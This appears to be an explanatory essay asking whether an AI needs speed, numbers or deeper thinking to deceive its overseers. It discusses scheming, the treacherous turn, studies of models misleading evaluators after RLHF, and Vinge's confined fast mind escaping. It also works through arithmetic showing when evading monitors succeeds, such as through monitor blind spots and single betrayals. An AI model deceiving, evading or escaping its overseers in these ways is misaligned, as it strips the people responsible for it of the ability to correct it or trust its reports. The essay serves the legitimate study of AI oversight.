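# Which Kind of Superintelligence an AI Would Need to Deceive Its Overseers

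## Three ways to be more intelligent than an overseer

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect far more capable than the best human minds. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous include the claim that such an intellect could deceive the people and programs that watch it, and so keep pursuing aims that they would have stopped had they known. A system could be cleverer than its overseers by thinking faster than they do, by existing in a great many copies, or by having thoughts that they cannot have. People who make the argument seldom specify which, and the claim can seem almost true by definition without that detail, since a cleverer party can presumably fool a duller one. An overseer who is too slow needs more time, and one who faces too many copies needs more staff, but neither would obviously help an overseer who could not follow the system's reasoning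 however long he looked at it.

An overseer is a person, an institution, or another AI system that checks an AI system's conduct and can correct or stop it. A monitor is an overseer, human or AI, that reads a system's outputs or actions and flags suspicious ones. The relevant capability gap is between the system and its overseer. Since some overseers are AI systems, a system that is more capable than humans may not be more capable than its overseer.

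### Deceiving and evading

Philosophers disagree about what deception is, but they start from the same traditional definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives it as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. An attempt to deceive therefore only counts as deception if it succeeds, so someone whose lie convinces nobody has lied without deceiving anyone.

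Deception also doesn't require a lie. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with Valentino the night before. If John concludes that the two have not met, Mary has deceived him with a true sentence. An overseer who verified every statement a system made could be deceived in the same way.

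The word "intentionally" excludes honest error. A language model that reports a wrong figure by mistake misleads its user but, on the traditional definition, does not deceive them. Some philosophers also allow for inadvertent deception, but the narrower definition better suits the argument about superintelligence, which concerns systems that mislead for a purpose.

Hiding something is harder to classify. Suppose someone removes a section of the newspaper so that a friend will not learn of an earthquake abroad. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan counted this as a negative kind of deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that the friend has no new false belief and is only ignorant. For AI oversight, it is convenient to accept the objection and call such cases evasion, which means escaping an overseer's notice without necessarily causing a false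 belief. A system evades its monitor if its misconduct sits in a log that nobody reads, or if it switches the monitor off. If it writes a false log entry that somebody reads and believes, it has deceived that person.

Deception and evasion can overlap. A supervisor who receives no alarm will normally infer that nothing alarming has happened. If the system kept quiet in order to produce that inference, it has deceived him as well as evaded him. But evasion may require only that the supervisor is looking elsewhere, whereas to deceive him the system must predict what he will conclude from the evidence it gives him.

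It matters little whether an AI monitor has beliefs, and so whether it can be deceived, because a person usually relies on its verdict and an AI can deceive that person through the monitor. In the same way, a customer can lie to a bank by typing false answers into its cash machine.

### Speed, number and quality

General definitions of superintelligence do not specify which advantage an AI would need to deceive its overseers. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Both definitions set a level of performance, whatever kind of mind reaches it. *AI as IA* (2025) quotes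 Bostrom calling his definition "noncommittal" about how superintelligence is implemented.

*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises writers for using "superintelligence", "ultraintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (roughly, AI with human breadth) interchangeably. It reserves "ultraintelligence" for an AI that surpasses humans both qualitatively and quantitatively and can improve its own architecture. Good's definition mentioned neither quality nor quantity, though he inferred from it that his machine could design better machines. *AI as IA* argues that people typically explain superintelligence as more of the same human intelligence. People who think of it that way are already thinking mainly of speed and number, perhaps without noticing.

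Bostrom distinguishes forms of superintelligence in chapter 3 of his book. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definition of a speed superintelligence, which "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". For example, a translator with this kind of intelligence could finish in a morning a novel that would take a colleague a year, but the translation would be no better. The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind.

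A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A large hospital is a modest step in this direction, since it can perform surgery, read scans and run a pharmacy on the same afternoon, though no single employee could do all three. Collectives do best at work that divides into parts that can be done in parallel, and they improve by adding members or by organising their existing members better.

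A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly more intelligent in kind. A dog watching its owner fill in a tax return would not understand the task even if it had more time or the help of other dogs. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes on the chapter for her online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes this kind of mind as one that carries out intellectual tasks humans cannot manage in practice. It need not be better or faster at the tasks they can. The distinction between quality and speed matters in practice because an overseer who must decide by Friday cannot use a calculation that would take him a million years, even though a person with enough paper and patience could in principle work through any computation by hand.

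The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had drawn a coarser distinction in 1993, between weak superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind run faster, and strong superhumanity, a mind that is more than that. Bostrom's scheme adds the number of minds, and it allows mixtures, since a system could have speed, numbers and quality at once. Grace suggested reading the chapter as a list of ways in which intelligence can be better, much as a baker can bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better ones. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* concludes that a system whose hardware is restricted for safety might think no faster than a person and still be superintelligent in quality.

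Sorting real advantages under these headings takes some care. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists several that AI has or could have over biological minds, including "internal processing speed". More computing power can raise this speed by running sequential steps faster or by running more steps in parallel, though in Bostrom's terms the parallel route is closer to number than to speed. Good had already seen that fast components might not be enough. He expected electronic components to pulse perhaps a million times faster than the brain's, but still thought it fairly probable that an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel". A machine with fast components can still think slowly if each thought takes a great many steps. Bostrom's chapter says that digital components are ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster, but those figures alone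 don't establish how much faster a machine would think.

Grace also doubted that a collective adds anything that speed could not. A collective has to divide its task and spend resources on communication between its members, each of whom works more slowly than a single mind with a comparable speedup. For example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. She answered the objection that groups bring diverse approaches by arguing that a single fast mind could try different approaches at different times. Her ranking seems right for problem solving, but it may not carry over to deception and evasion, where the overseer may have to look in many places at once.

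How much a collective gains from having more members is uncertain. One participant in Grace's reading group reported that significant advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, which would have left total significant output roughly constant. He blamed the decline on how science is organised. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and nobody had data that would decide between the explanations. A forum comment is weak evidence, but it gives a reason not to infer a collective's strength from its headcount.

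Bostrom's view of collectives seems to have shifted. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and explicitly excluded companies and the scientific community. He wrote that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than a single brain. For instance, one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. By 2014 he was willing to count a system of many smaller intellects, provided it performed well enough.

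The old objection bears on oversight because one of the overseer's main tools is conversation, in which he asks the system what it did and judges the answer. A collective that coordinates slowly might handle such questioning badly and still do very well at anything it could prepare in advance. Grace makes a similar observation about the American retailer Target. If someone steals chewing gum, an employee reacts at the speed of one person, and any intelligence the company adds went into its procedures months or years before. But this limit may apply to companies rather than to collectives in general. Companies have no equivalent of the high-bandwidth sharing that *From AGI to ASI* describes as possible between copies of one AI system. The copies could share even the raw signal from which they learn, such as averaged gradient updates, which are the numerical adjustments that change a neural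 network during training.

The general definitions also fit the argument about deception poorly, because they require superiority in virtually all domains, whereas an overseer usually checks conduct in a few. *AI as IA* classes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as a narrow superintelligence. A system that is superhuman only at what its overseer inspects might be superior enough to deceive that overseer without being superintelligent in Bostrom's sense.

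### Direct and indirect reach

Each form does some tasks well by itself, which Bostrom called its direct reach. Speed suits a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, number suits searching a large archive, and quality suits a problem on which ordinary thinkers would make no progress. A form's indirect reach is everything it could do after building the other forms. Bostrom held that all three have the same indirect reach because each could eventually produce the others. For example, a mind that was merely fast could spend its extra time on AI research until it had designed a better mind.

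Even if speed and number can turn into quality in this way, so that a system would end with all three whichever it started with, the order in which it gains them matters for a deception argument. Designing and building a new kind of mind takes time and hardware, and overseers exist to notice exactly this sort of conduct. Suppose that only quality can deceive a certain overseer, and that the system has only speed. It must then complete the whole project under that overseer's watch before it can deceive him. Indirect reach therefore helps only if the system's direct reach is already enough to get the construction past the overseer.

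The exception is when the overseers themselves have the system design its successor. The system then does not need to hide the construction, and the gap can widen with the overseers' consent. It might still have to hide what it was putting into the design, but that is less to hide than a secret research programme.

### An advantage that is not intelligence

Mary knew about the date and John did not, but he was no duller than she was. Likewise, the seller of a used car may be less intelligent than the buyer in every respect and still sell him a car with a faulty gearbox, because the seller has driven it for six years. For an AI system, private information is information the system has and its overseer lacks, such as the system's own intentions or the contents of a long file. This information gives the system an advantage without making it more intelligent, but people arguing about superintelligence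 can easily attribute the advantage to intelligence.

Some information is private only because it takes too much time or effort to obtain. An overseer could read a long file if he had a week to spare, and an overseer that was itself a fast AI system could read it at once. This kind of private information overlaps with the gaps of speed and number. *From AGI to ASI* notes that current language models can take in several books in seconds and that an AI's working memory can be dramatically larger than a human's, so even a system of ordinary depth may know more about the case in hand than the person judging it. A system's intentions, by contrast, may not be written down anywhere, and the overseer has to infer them from conduct that the system itself chooses.

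An overseer can also know things the system does not, such as which tasks are tests or which outputs a second reader will check. The system's success could then depend on guessing correctly, even if it were superior in speed, number and quality.

The claim that a superintelligence would fool its overseers could rest on any of three views about what deception requires. The first is that quality is necessary, meaning that the system must have thoughts its overseers can't follow, or they will eventually catch it. The second is that speed and number are enough, so a mind no deeper than its overseers' could deceive them if it ran fast enough or in enough copies. The third is that deception requires no superior intelligence, only private information and ordinary competence, in which case the word "superintelligent" adds less to the argument than it appears to. The first view is incompatible with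 the other two, but those are compatible with each other, since an equal might deceive an overseer occasionally and a much faster equal might do it reliably. The answer may also differ between evasion and deception, and between AI monitors and human ones.

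## The deception argument step by step, and how much needs no superior intelligence

An argument that a superintelligence would fool its overseers has to explain why the system would want to as well as how it would manage it. Motive is a large subject of its own, so suppose that an AI system already has an aim its overseers would put a stop to if they knew of it. To pursue that aim in spite of them, it must meet five conditions:

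1. It knows what the overseers check, and when.
2. There is some harmful act that they would not flag.
3. It finds that act.
4. It carries the act out without a slip for as long as necessary.
5. It survives any later investigation.

The list covers evasion as well as deception.

### What each condition takes

A bookkeeper who steals from a small firm can meet all five conditions without being cleverer than her employer. She knows that the auditor comes in March and looks only at large payments, because she was there last March. She has noticed that this leaves small payments unchecked, so she keeps the amounts small and her story consistent. With luck, nobody ever goes back through the old invoices. Her advantages are private information and care. A more intelligent thief might do better, but the kind of intelligence that would help differs from one condition to the next.

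A system mainly needs information to know how it will be checked, and the overseer usually starts with more of it. Some of what the overseer knows will reach the system anyway. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Scheming AIs* (2023), uses the term "situational awareness" for a model's understanding that it is a model in training and of what that training rewards. He expects advanced systems that do real tasks on the internet to have it by default, since it is useful and they will come across the relevant facts. But overseers can keep the schedule of checks secret and set traps. Carlsmith compares the system to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police keep staging tempting opportunities and control much of what he reads. Thinking faster, or in more copies, would not reveal a secret that nobody has written down, though a mind of higher quality might infer it from clues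 that others would miss.

A system can deceive people while knowing nothing about its overseers. *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* describes a hypothetical AI that is rewarded whenever the balance of a real bank account rises, and that learns to trick strangers by email into sending it money. It could do this without knowing that it was an AI or that anyone was training it. Its developers could still read the emails it sent, and if they never did, it would have avoided detection by luck. To avoid detection reliably, it would need to know about their checks.

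Whether there is a harmful act that the overseer would not flag depends on the overseer and the task, and if there is none, no amount of thinking will create one. Even the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human at tic-tac-toe. In a richer setting, a more capable system has more acts to choose from, so one of them is more likely to escape notice. Speed adds acts that are over before anyone can respond, and number adds acts that the overseer would find only by reading more than he has time for. Quality adds acts whose harm he would not see even if he studied them. Private information has much the same effect without superior intelligence, since an instruction to ship a part looks harmless to anyone who does not know that the part is cracked.

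A system must search for the act, though an insider may not have to. Greater speed or numbers would shorten the search. If the system learns by trying things out, it risks being caught at each attempt. Searching by thought alone is safer, but it requires an accurate picture of the overseers. Quality of intelligence matters most if the act is one that ordinary thinkers would never consider.

Pretending takes work that honesty does not. Carlsmith points out that an innocent man asked where he was on the night of a murder only has to remember, while the murderer has to invent an alibi and keep it consistent with everything the police may know. An AI with a hidden aim would have to work out that good behaviour in training serves that aim, and then check repeatedly whether the time had come to stop behaving well. If it also did damage in the meantime, such as sabotaging safety research, it would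 have to cover that up. Sabotage is optional, and it is by far the hardest part. A spy in the Manhattan Project could act exactly as a loyal employee would until he began to sabotage the work.

Carlsmith roughly estimated the smallest of these burdens, the computation needed to decide to behave well. If a network can perform just under 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and the decision takes ten of them, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He calls the calculation "initial and hazy". It also leaves out the checking, which probably takes more computation, because a system might store the decision but would have to keep checking whether it was time to stop behaving well. A system that uses too much computation on this will do worse at its task, and training will penalise it. One that waits too long gives its overseers time to improve their methods.

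A system with a large advantage in speed could easily meet these demands. If an overseer expects an answer within a minute, a fast enough system can spend the equivalent of a week on its cover story, and a second copy could check the story for contradictions. But neither requires thoughts that the overseer could not have, since he could prepare an equally good lie himself if he had a week.

Speed helps much less with the fifth condition, because an investigator can spend six months on what a system did in an afternoon and can call in colleagues. A system with many copies could plant matching evidence in many places, but it would also leave more places to search and more copies to question. The system's private information shrinks as the investigator collects records. Higher-quality intelligence would help if it let the system foresee what an investigator might look for, including with methods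 that nobody has invented yet. But a system that has meanwhile grown too powerful for anyone to stop does not need to survive an investigation.

### Which advantage the best-known arguments assume

The standard account of an AI that deceives its developers is the treacherous turn, which Bostrom described in *Superintelligence*. An AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom imagines a long period in which machines become safer as they get smarter. Driverless vehicles crash less often, and military robots hit fewer of the wrong targets. Researchers then test a new general AI in a sandbox, a closed test environment. It passes every test, so they take it as another case of a smarter machine being safer and let it out.

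The deception here takes very little of the AI's intelligence. While the AI is weak it really does cooperate, so an overseer who read every line of its output would find nothing to flag. It conceals only its intention, which is private information, by acting as an honest system would, much as Mary misled John with a true sentence. A bank clerk who plans to steal can do the same by working honestly for ten years until somebody gives him the keys to the vault. Bostrom's AI needs its superior strength when it strikes, because it must then prevail over people who can see what it is doing. He does not say in that passage whether the strength would come from speed, number or quality, and any of them might be enough for his argument.

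Two of his variations differ on this point. In one, the AI does not mind being shut down, because it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals. It malfunctions in a reassuring way so that the engineers who examine the failure draw a false lesson and trust the next system too much. This is much harder than behaving well, since the AI must predict what experts will conclude from evidence it can no longer adjust. In the other, the AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and it does so by being useful until it becomes intelligent enough to realise that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. Before then it has no plan to hide, so its good conduct is not deceptive on the traditional definition, and an overseer who could read its thoughts would find nothing wrong.

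Carlsmith considers a more modest system. He asks whether AIs will perform well in training as a way of gaining power later, which he calls scheming. He puts the probability at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model that is only "somewhat-better-than-human-level", a number he says comes from his gut. He thinks the risk is greater with more powerful models, which may be better placed to escape and to coordinate with one another. A somewhat better model could be one that thinks faster or one that thinks more deeply, but its margin over humans is small in either case, so the effort needed for concealment matters. Carlsmith suggests that people who think scheming would be easy are picturing something like an adult playing a bluffing game against children. He thinks a slightly superhuman model, heavily monitored by people and AI assistants who try to trap it, could quite easily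 see that scheming would serve its goals. It would find it harder to tell when to act, and harder still to do damage undetected in the meantime.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* mostly assumes an advantage of quality. A powerful AI, he argues, searches among options that people do not consider, so they cannot foresee everything it might do or work out all the consequences of what it proposes. For example, someone in the thirteenth century could study the correct design of an air conditioner and still not see why cold air would come out. This is close to what he elsewhere calls strong uncontainability, where the overseer would not expect the plan to work even if someone explained it. An advantage of this kind supports the claim that there is an act the overseers would not flag and that the system would find it, but it gives much less reason to think that the system would never slip up.

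Some of Yudkowsky's other points require no such gap. He remarks that nobody could guarantee to understand all the effects of a plan from a hostile human as clever as he is. He also argues that an AI that understands its situation can choose what to show its overseers, including how intelligent it seems. A prisoner preparing for a parole hearing can do the same. These points seem correct, and they are reasons to worry about systems that are only as capable as people. But they don't support the stronger claim that overseers would have no chance.

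### How "near" becomes "undetectable"

Someone who has absorbed these arguments can easily reason as follows:

1. AI systems that think about as well as people do, but much faster and in enormous numbers, are near.
2. Such systems are superintelligent.
3. A superintelligence could make plans whose harm its overseers would not recognise.
4. Therefore, AI that overseers cannot detect is near.

Each premise may be true on some reading, but "superintelligent" has to mean different things in the second and third premises. The second is plausible for speed and collective superintelligence, and the third for quality superintelligence. If the word means speed or collective superintelligence throughout, the third premise implies that an overseer with plenty of time and help could read a plan of merely human depth and still not recognise the harm in it. That might be true of some plans, but it needs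 an argument. If the word means quality superintelligence throughout, the second premise is false unless many ordinary minds running quickly amount to a deeper one, which is a large assumption to build into a definition.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, has separate terms for two of the things that people confuse here. "Supercapability" means being highly capable at tasks that are useful for gaining power. "Supernumerosity" means that there are very many capable AIs, which could happen quickly because software is easy to copy. Supercapability isn't quite the same as quality, since a system might perform well merely by being fast. But Bales and colleagues treat supercapability and supernumerosity as separate reasons why AI might gain power, and supernumerosity, which they take from Holden Karnofsky,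 would not make any single system's plans hard to understand.

The argument needs another premise to get from the speed and number of AI systems to the quality of their thinking. The obvious candidate is what Bales and colleagues call the Singularity Hypothesis, which holds that human-level AI will unlock rapid further progress, ending in systems far more capable than any human. They discuss various objections to it. Even if it is true, the date in the conclusion then depends on how long that further progress takes. The earlier systems would also have to get that research past their overseers, unless the overseers had asked for it.

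Alternatively, the missing premise could be that speed and number alone can prevent overseers from recognizing a plan. Quality would then be unnecessary, but more time or more staff should help the overseers, so the person making the argument has to show that overseers could never get enough.

Apart from the ambiguity, the conclusion also claims more than the argument supports. An overseer who does not recognise a plan as harmful need not approve it. He could refuse any plan he can't follow, as a pharmacist refuses to fill a prescription she can't read, though he would lose the benefit of any good plans he refused. And a system whose plan nobody could recognise as harmful might still be exposed by a clumsy lie about something else.

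Overseers may have trouble well before these questions are settled. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that several of the most advanced models of the time behaved in ways consistent with scheming in tests developed with the evaluation company Apollo Research. This is evidence that models without general superiority to humans will try to deceive, at least under test conditions. The tests could not measure how often they would succeed, since the researchers could count only the attempts they noticed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large international group of experts, judged that current systems showed early signs of the abilities needed to undermine oversight, but not at a level that would let them escape human control.

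### Five hundred occasions

Suppose a system must mislead its overseers on 500 occasions, each with an independent 1% chance of detection. Its chance of escaping detection every time is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, and it is more likely than not to be caught by the 69th occasion. In general, if the chance of detection is p on each of n independent occasions, the system escapes with probability (1 − p)^n. To have an even chance of lasting all 500 occasions, it would need to reduce the risk to about 0.14% each time. To have a 90% chance, it would need to reduce the risk to about 0.02%, or one detection in roughly 4,700 occasions.

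Reliability therefore matters more here than brilliance. A master criminal who thinks of schemes that would occur to nobody else, but makes a revealing mistake one time in a hundred, has the 0.7% chance already calculated of escaping detection over 500 occasions. A dull clerk with one modest scheme, who makes such a mistake one time in ten thousand, has about a 95% chance. Better thinking helps to the extent that it prevents mistakes, but finding a better scheme and never contradicting oneself are different abilities, and people who are good at one are often bad at the other.

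Speed can make deception more reliable. A system that has time to review each move before making it, and that catches nine in ten of its own mistakes, cuts a 1% risk of detection per move to 0.1%. Its chance of going undetected through 500 moves then rises from 0.7% to about 61%. Extra copies help less. If a single detection exposes them all, 500 copies that each take one 1% risk are as likely to be caught as one copy that takes 500 such risks. Copies could review one another's work, but identical copies would tend to overlook the same mistakes.

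All these figures assume independence, which is often false. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a monitor cannot detect a certain kind of misconduct at all, and that otherwise it catches 2% of cases. The average chance of detection per occasion is still 1%, but the system now has about a 50% chance of going undetected on all 500 occasions, because a monitor that cannot detect the misconduct will miss it every time. For a given average, uncertainty about how good the monitor is can only raise the probability that a deceiver escapes detection. Likewise, if a deceptive system would pass all of a hundred safety tests, passing them all is no better evidence of honesty than passing one.

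Other kinds of dependence favour the overseer. A lie that makes him suspicious may lead him to check the next one more closely, and each new lie has to agree with all the earlier ones. If the chance of detection were 1% for the first 250 occasions and 2% for the rest, the system would have about a 0.05% chance of escaping detection, less than a tenth of the original figure. Records also let today's check uncover misconduct from last month that initially went undetected.

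The deceiver can also choose how often to misbehave. It may act only when it thinks nobody is looking, or behave well 499 times and misbehave once. The treacherous turn is the extreme case. If all the system's conduct before the strike is truly cooperative, checks on that conduct have almost no chance of finding anything, and adding more achieves little unless they can reveal intentions. The arithmetic is therefore a good argument against a long campaign of sabotage but a poor one against a single betrayal. A single betrayal still requires the system to judge correctly when it can succeed, and the traps that Carlsmith describes are meant to make it misjudge.

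### How well people catch ordinary liars

The 1% figure is only an illustration. Research on human lie detection gives some idea of the real chances when the deceiver is no more intelligent than the judge. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without special training or aids such as a polygraph. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

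An overseer who relies on listening to the system can therefore be fooled by one no more intelligent than he is. The problem is worse when lies are rare. The judges wrongly called 39% of true statements lies. If only one statement in a hundred were a lie, about 99 of every hundred statements that such a judge called lies would be true, so he would soon learn, or be told, to ignore his suspicions.

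However, people outside the laboratory rarely detect lies from the liar's manner. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students to recall how they had once discovered that someone had lied to them. Most often the students had relied on information from other people or on physical evidence, and the discovery often took days, weeks or longer. The bookkeeper's employer is more likely to catch her from a bank statement than from her expression. The study covered only discovered lies, so it doesn't show what share of lies are discovered.

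The two studies suggest that deceivers of ordinary ability do well in conversation but are more likely to be caught afterwards. The same may be true of AI, since computers can record nearly everything it does. But these records help an overseer only if the AI cannot alter them and somebody reads them in time. Discovering a lie months later is of little use to an overseer who had to decide within minutes.

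### A model that trained on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had limited time to judge a model's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train language models. People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to get high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers that look right, this could teach the model to produce them. Nobody has to intend this, and the model doesn't have to be especially capable.

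Wen and colleagues used two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes and access to the passage, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes and the ability to run tests. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF. RLHF made the evaluators more likely to approve outputs but hardly improved the models' accuracy. The evaluators' error rate on programs rose from 31% to 46%. On questions, it rose from 41% to 48% with one version of the training and from 43% to 59% with another, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

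The evaluators did not become lazier after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on questions, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The questions were within human understanding, since the study took its correct answers from groups of people who had read the same passages without a time limit. The evaluators lacked time rather than the ability to understand, and the model that misled them was not a superintelligence. The experiment does not establish that the model knew its answers were wrong, so it may not have deceived them in the strict sense.

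Later work has cast doubt on the explanation. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The model that supplied the ratings had not seen the passages, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being right. About a third of the programming problems were also cut off. A model has little to learn except how to be convincing when it cannot find the right answer and its judge could not recognise it.

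Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the complete passages. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. They attribute the original effect entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs makes this doubtful. When they used the newer model with the cut passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. Something besides the missing text must therefore have contributed to the original effect, and they lacked the computing budget to find out what. They also did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators.

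The original team replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that they had deliberately withheld the passages from the rating model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. Some overseers do lack that time. But the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and mentioned neither feature, so it is weak evidence about what well-run training does. The critics accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback.

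The dispute is about how such a model arises. Nobody has shown that the evaluators' error rates were wrong, and those rates are more striking evidence about oversight if the critics are right about the missing text. In that case, the model had usually seen too little of the passage during training to know the answer, yet it misled evaluators who had the whole passage on screen. Its main advantage was that they had only three minutes to read it.

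## Speed: outthinking a slower overseer

The researchers in that study gave the evaluators only a few minutes, but a mind that thought fast enough could leave human overseers short of time on almost any schedule. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, therefore argued that nobody could keep such a mind confined. He asked readers to imagine being locked in at home, with a limited data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the readers would find a way to escape, given some years of their own time.

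A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so at that ratio a year of the prisoner's thought takes about 32 seconds outside. The prisoner has 114 years to think while a keeper is at lunch for an hour, and eleven and a half days to take advantage of a one-second lapse in a keeper's attention.

Vinge calls this kind of mind weakly superhuman. He expected it to "burn out in a few weeks of outside time", though at a million to one, three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. Later in the essay he suggests that a mind whose capacity never grew would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. Three thousand years would pass in about 26 hours outside. The prisoner may therefore do most of his useful thinking on the first day, though that day would give him more than 2,000 years to think.

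The argument leaves open how he gets out. He might act while nobody is looking, which is evasion and takes little cleverness. But if his keepers read his only link to the outside, he may need their help, which he would have to get by persuading or deceiving them.

Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who, according to Vinge, thought people could confine such machines and safely examine and use their results. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler had drawn more hopeful conclusions from the same ratio. He estimated that a brainlike electronic device would run about a million times faster than a brain and do a year of a human engineer's design work every ten seconds. He thought this speed would help make AI systems trustworthy, because they would have "more time for second thoughts". He also expected people to use intelligent machines to check one another. A monitor as fast as the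 machine it checked would close the gap in speed.

The book describes sealed laboratories that let out information but no dangerous devices, so that people can pause between designing something and releasing it. Unlike the molecular machines in these laboratories, a confined mind might choose what information to send out. An engineer can take a month to check the drawings for a bridge, even if the designer finished them in ten seconds. But a fast designer who wanted to hide a flaw could have spent the equivalent of a thousand years on it, so it matters how much ordinary thought can achieve in that time.

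### How much depth speed can buy

Vinge doubted that speed alone would produce insight. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would arrive at any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would take less than nine hours. He thought the best guesses about the world after superhuman intelligence arrives come from thinking about strong superhumanity. But his argument against confinement doesn't rely on strong superhumanity, because he thought an ordinary human mind would get out if it ran fast enough.

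The dog example shows that speed can fail to produce insight, but it may not tell us much about people. Unlike dogs, people can write down what they learn and build on it later. A thousand years of human thought might therefore achieve much more than a thousand years of a dog's, even if it fell short of what a better mind would see at once.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which they design ever faster ones. Suppose that human-level AI systems need two years of their own time to double their speed. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year, and the third six months. The total approaches four years, by which time the speed would have grown without limit if physics allowed it. Either explosion could in principle happen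 without the other. Chalmers also assumes that greater speed alone does not count as greater intelligence.

He then imagines speed and intelligence growing together, with each new machine twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations the machines would be about a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent. The 10% is only an illustration, but it means that an explosion in both could consist mostly of speed gains for some time.

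The distinction affects what one can infer from Chalmers's pessimism about confinement. He argues that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a simulated world would almost certainly get out, because it could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out what to say. But by "superintelligence" he means a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and Vinge's prisoner does not fit that definition. Chalmers thinks we have a better chance of containing earlier, less intelligent systems, at least for a while.

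A simple model of planning gives a rough idea of how speed compares with better judgement. Suppose that a planner has *b* options at each step and examines every possible sequence of steps. There are *b^d* sequences of length *d*, so a planner with time to examine *N* of them can look ahead

*d* = log *N* / log *b* steps.

With ten options per step and time to examine a million positions, the planner can search six steps ahead. If it thinks a thousand times faster, it can search nine. Each further thousandfold increase in speed adds three steps, because every extra step multiplies the work by ten.

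Now suppose the planner gets no faster but learns to recognise seven of the ten options at each step as hopeless without examining them. With three options left, it can look about 12.6 steps ahead by examining the same million positions. To match that by speed alone, it would have to think nearly four million times faster. A given increase in speed adds a fixed number of steps, whereas this improvement in judgement roughly doubles the depth. The two also reinforce each other, since a thousandfold increase in speed gives the planner with better judgement 6.3 extra steps.

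The model overstates the value of judgement by assuming that it never makes mistakes. If a planner relying on judgement has a 5% chance of discarding the right option at each step, it will lose the best twelve-step plan almost half the time. A fast planner that examines every option never loses a plan this way.

It may also underrate speed, since many problems do not branch like this. A safe with six ten-digit dials may take a million attempts to open if all six must be right at once. If each dial clicks at its correct digit, the safe takes at most sixty attempts, and someone who works a thousand times faster can open a safe with a thousand times as many dials in the same time. Speed is very valuable when each step gives feedback. A programmer who can test every line gets such feedback, but someone trying to deceive an overseer usually doesn't, because overseers seldom say which part of a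 story they doubted.

The overseer's possible responses also use up the system's search budget. If the system can say ten things and the overseer can answer each in ten ways, every exchange multiplies the possibilities by a hundred, so a system that can examine a million positions can plan only three exchanges ahead. If it knew exactly how the overseer would answer, it could plan six. Without that knowledge, it would have to think a million times faster to plan that far. Good information about an overseer can therefore help as much as a very large advantage in speed.

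By the same arithmetic, an overseer sees further ahead if he takes more time. If he works on a problem continuously for a month instead of an hour, his budget grows 720-fold and he sees almost three steps further. That nearly cancels a thousandfold disadvantage in speed, but cancelling a millionfold disadvantage would take him 114 years.

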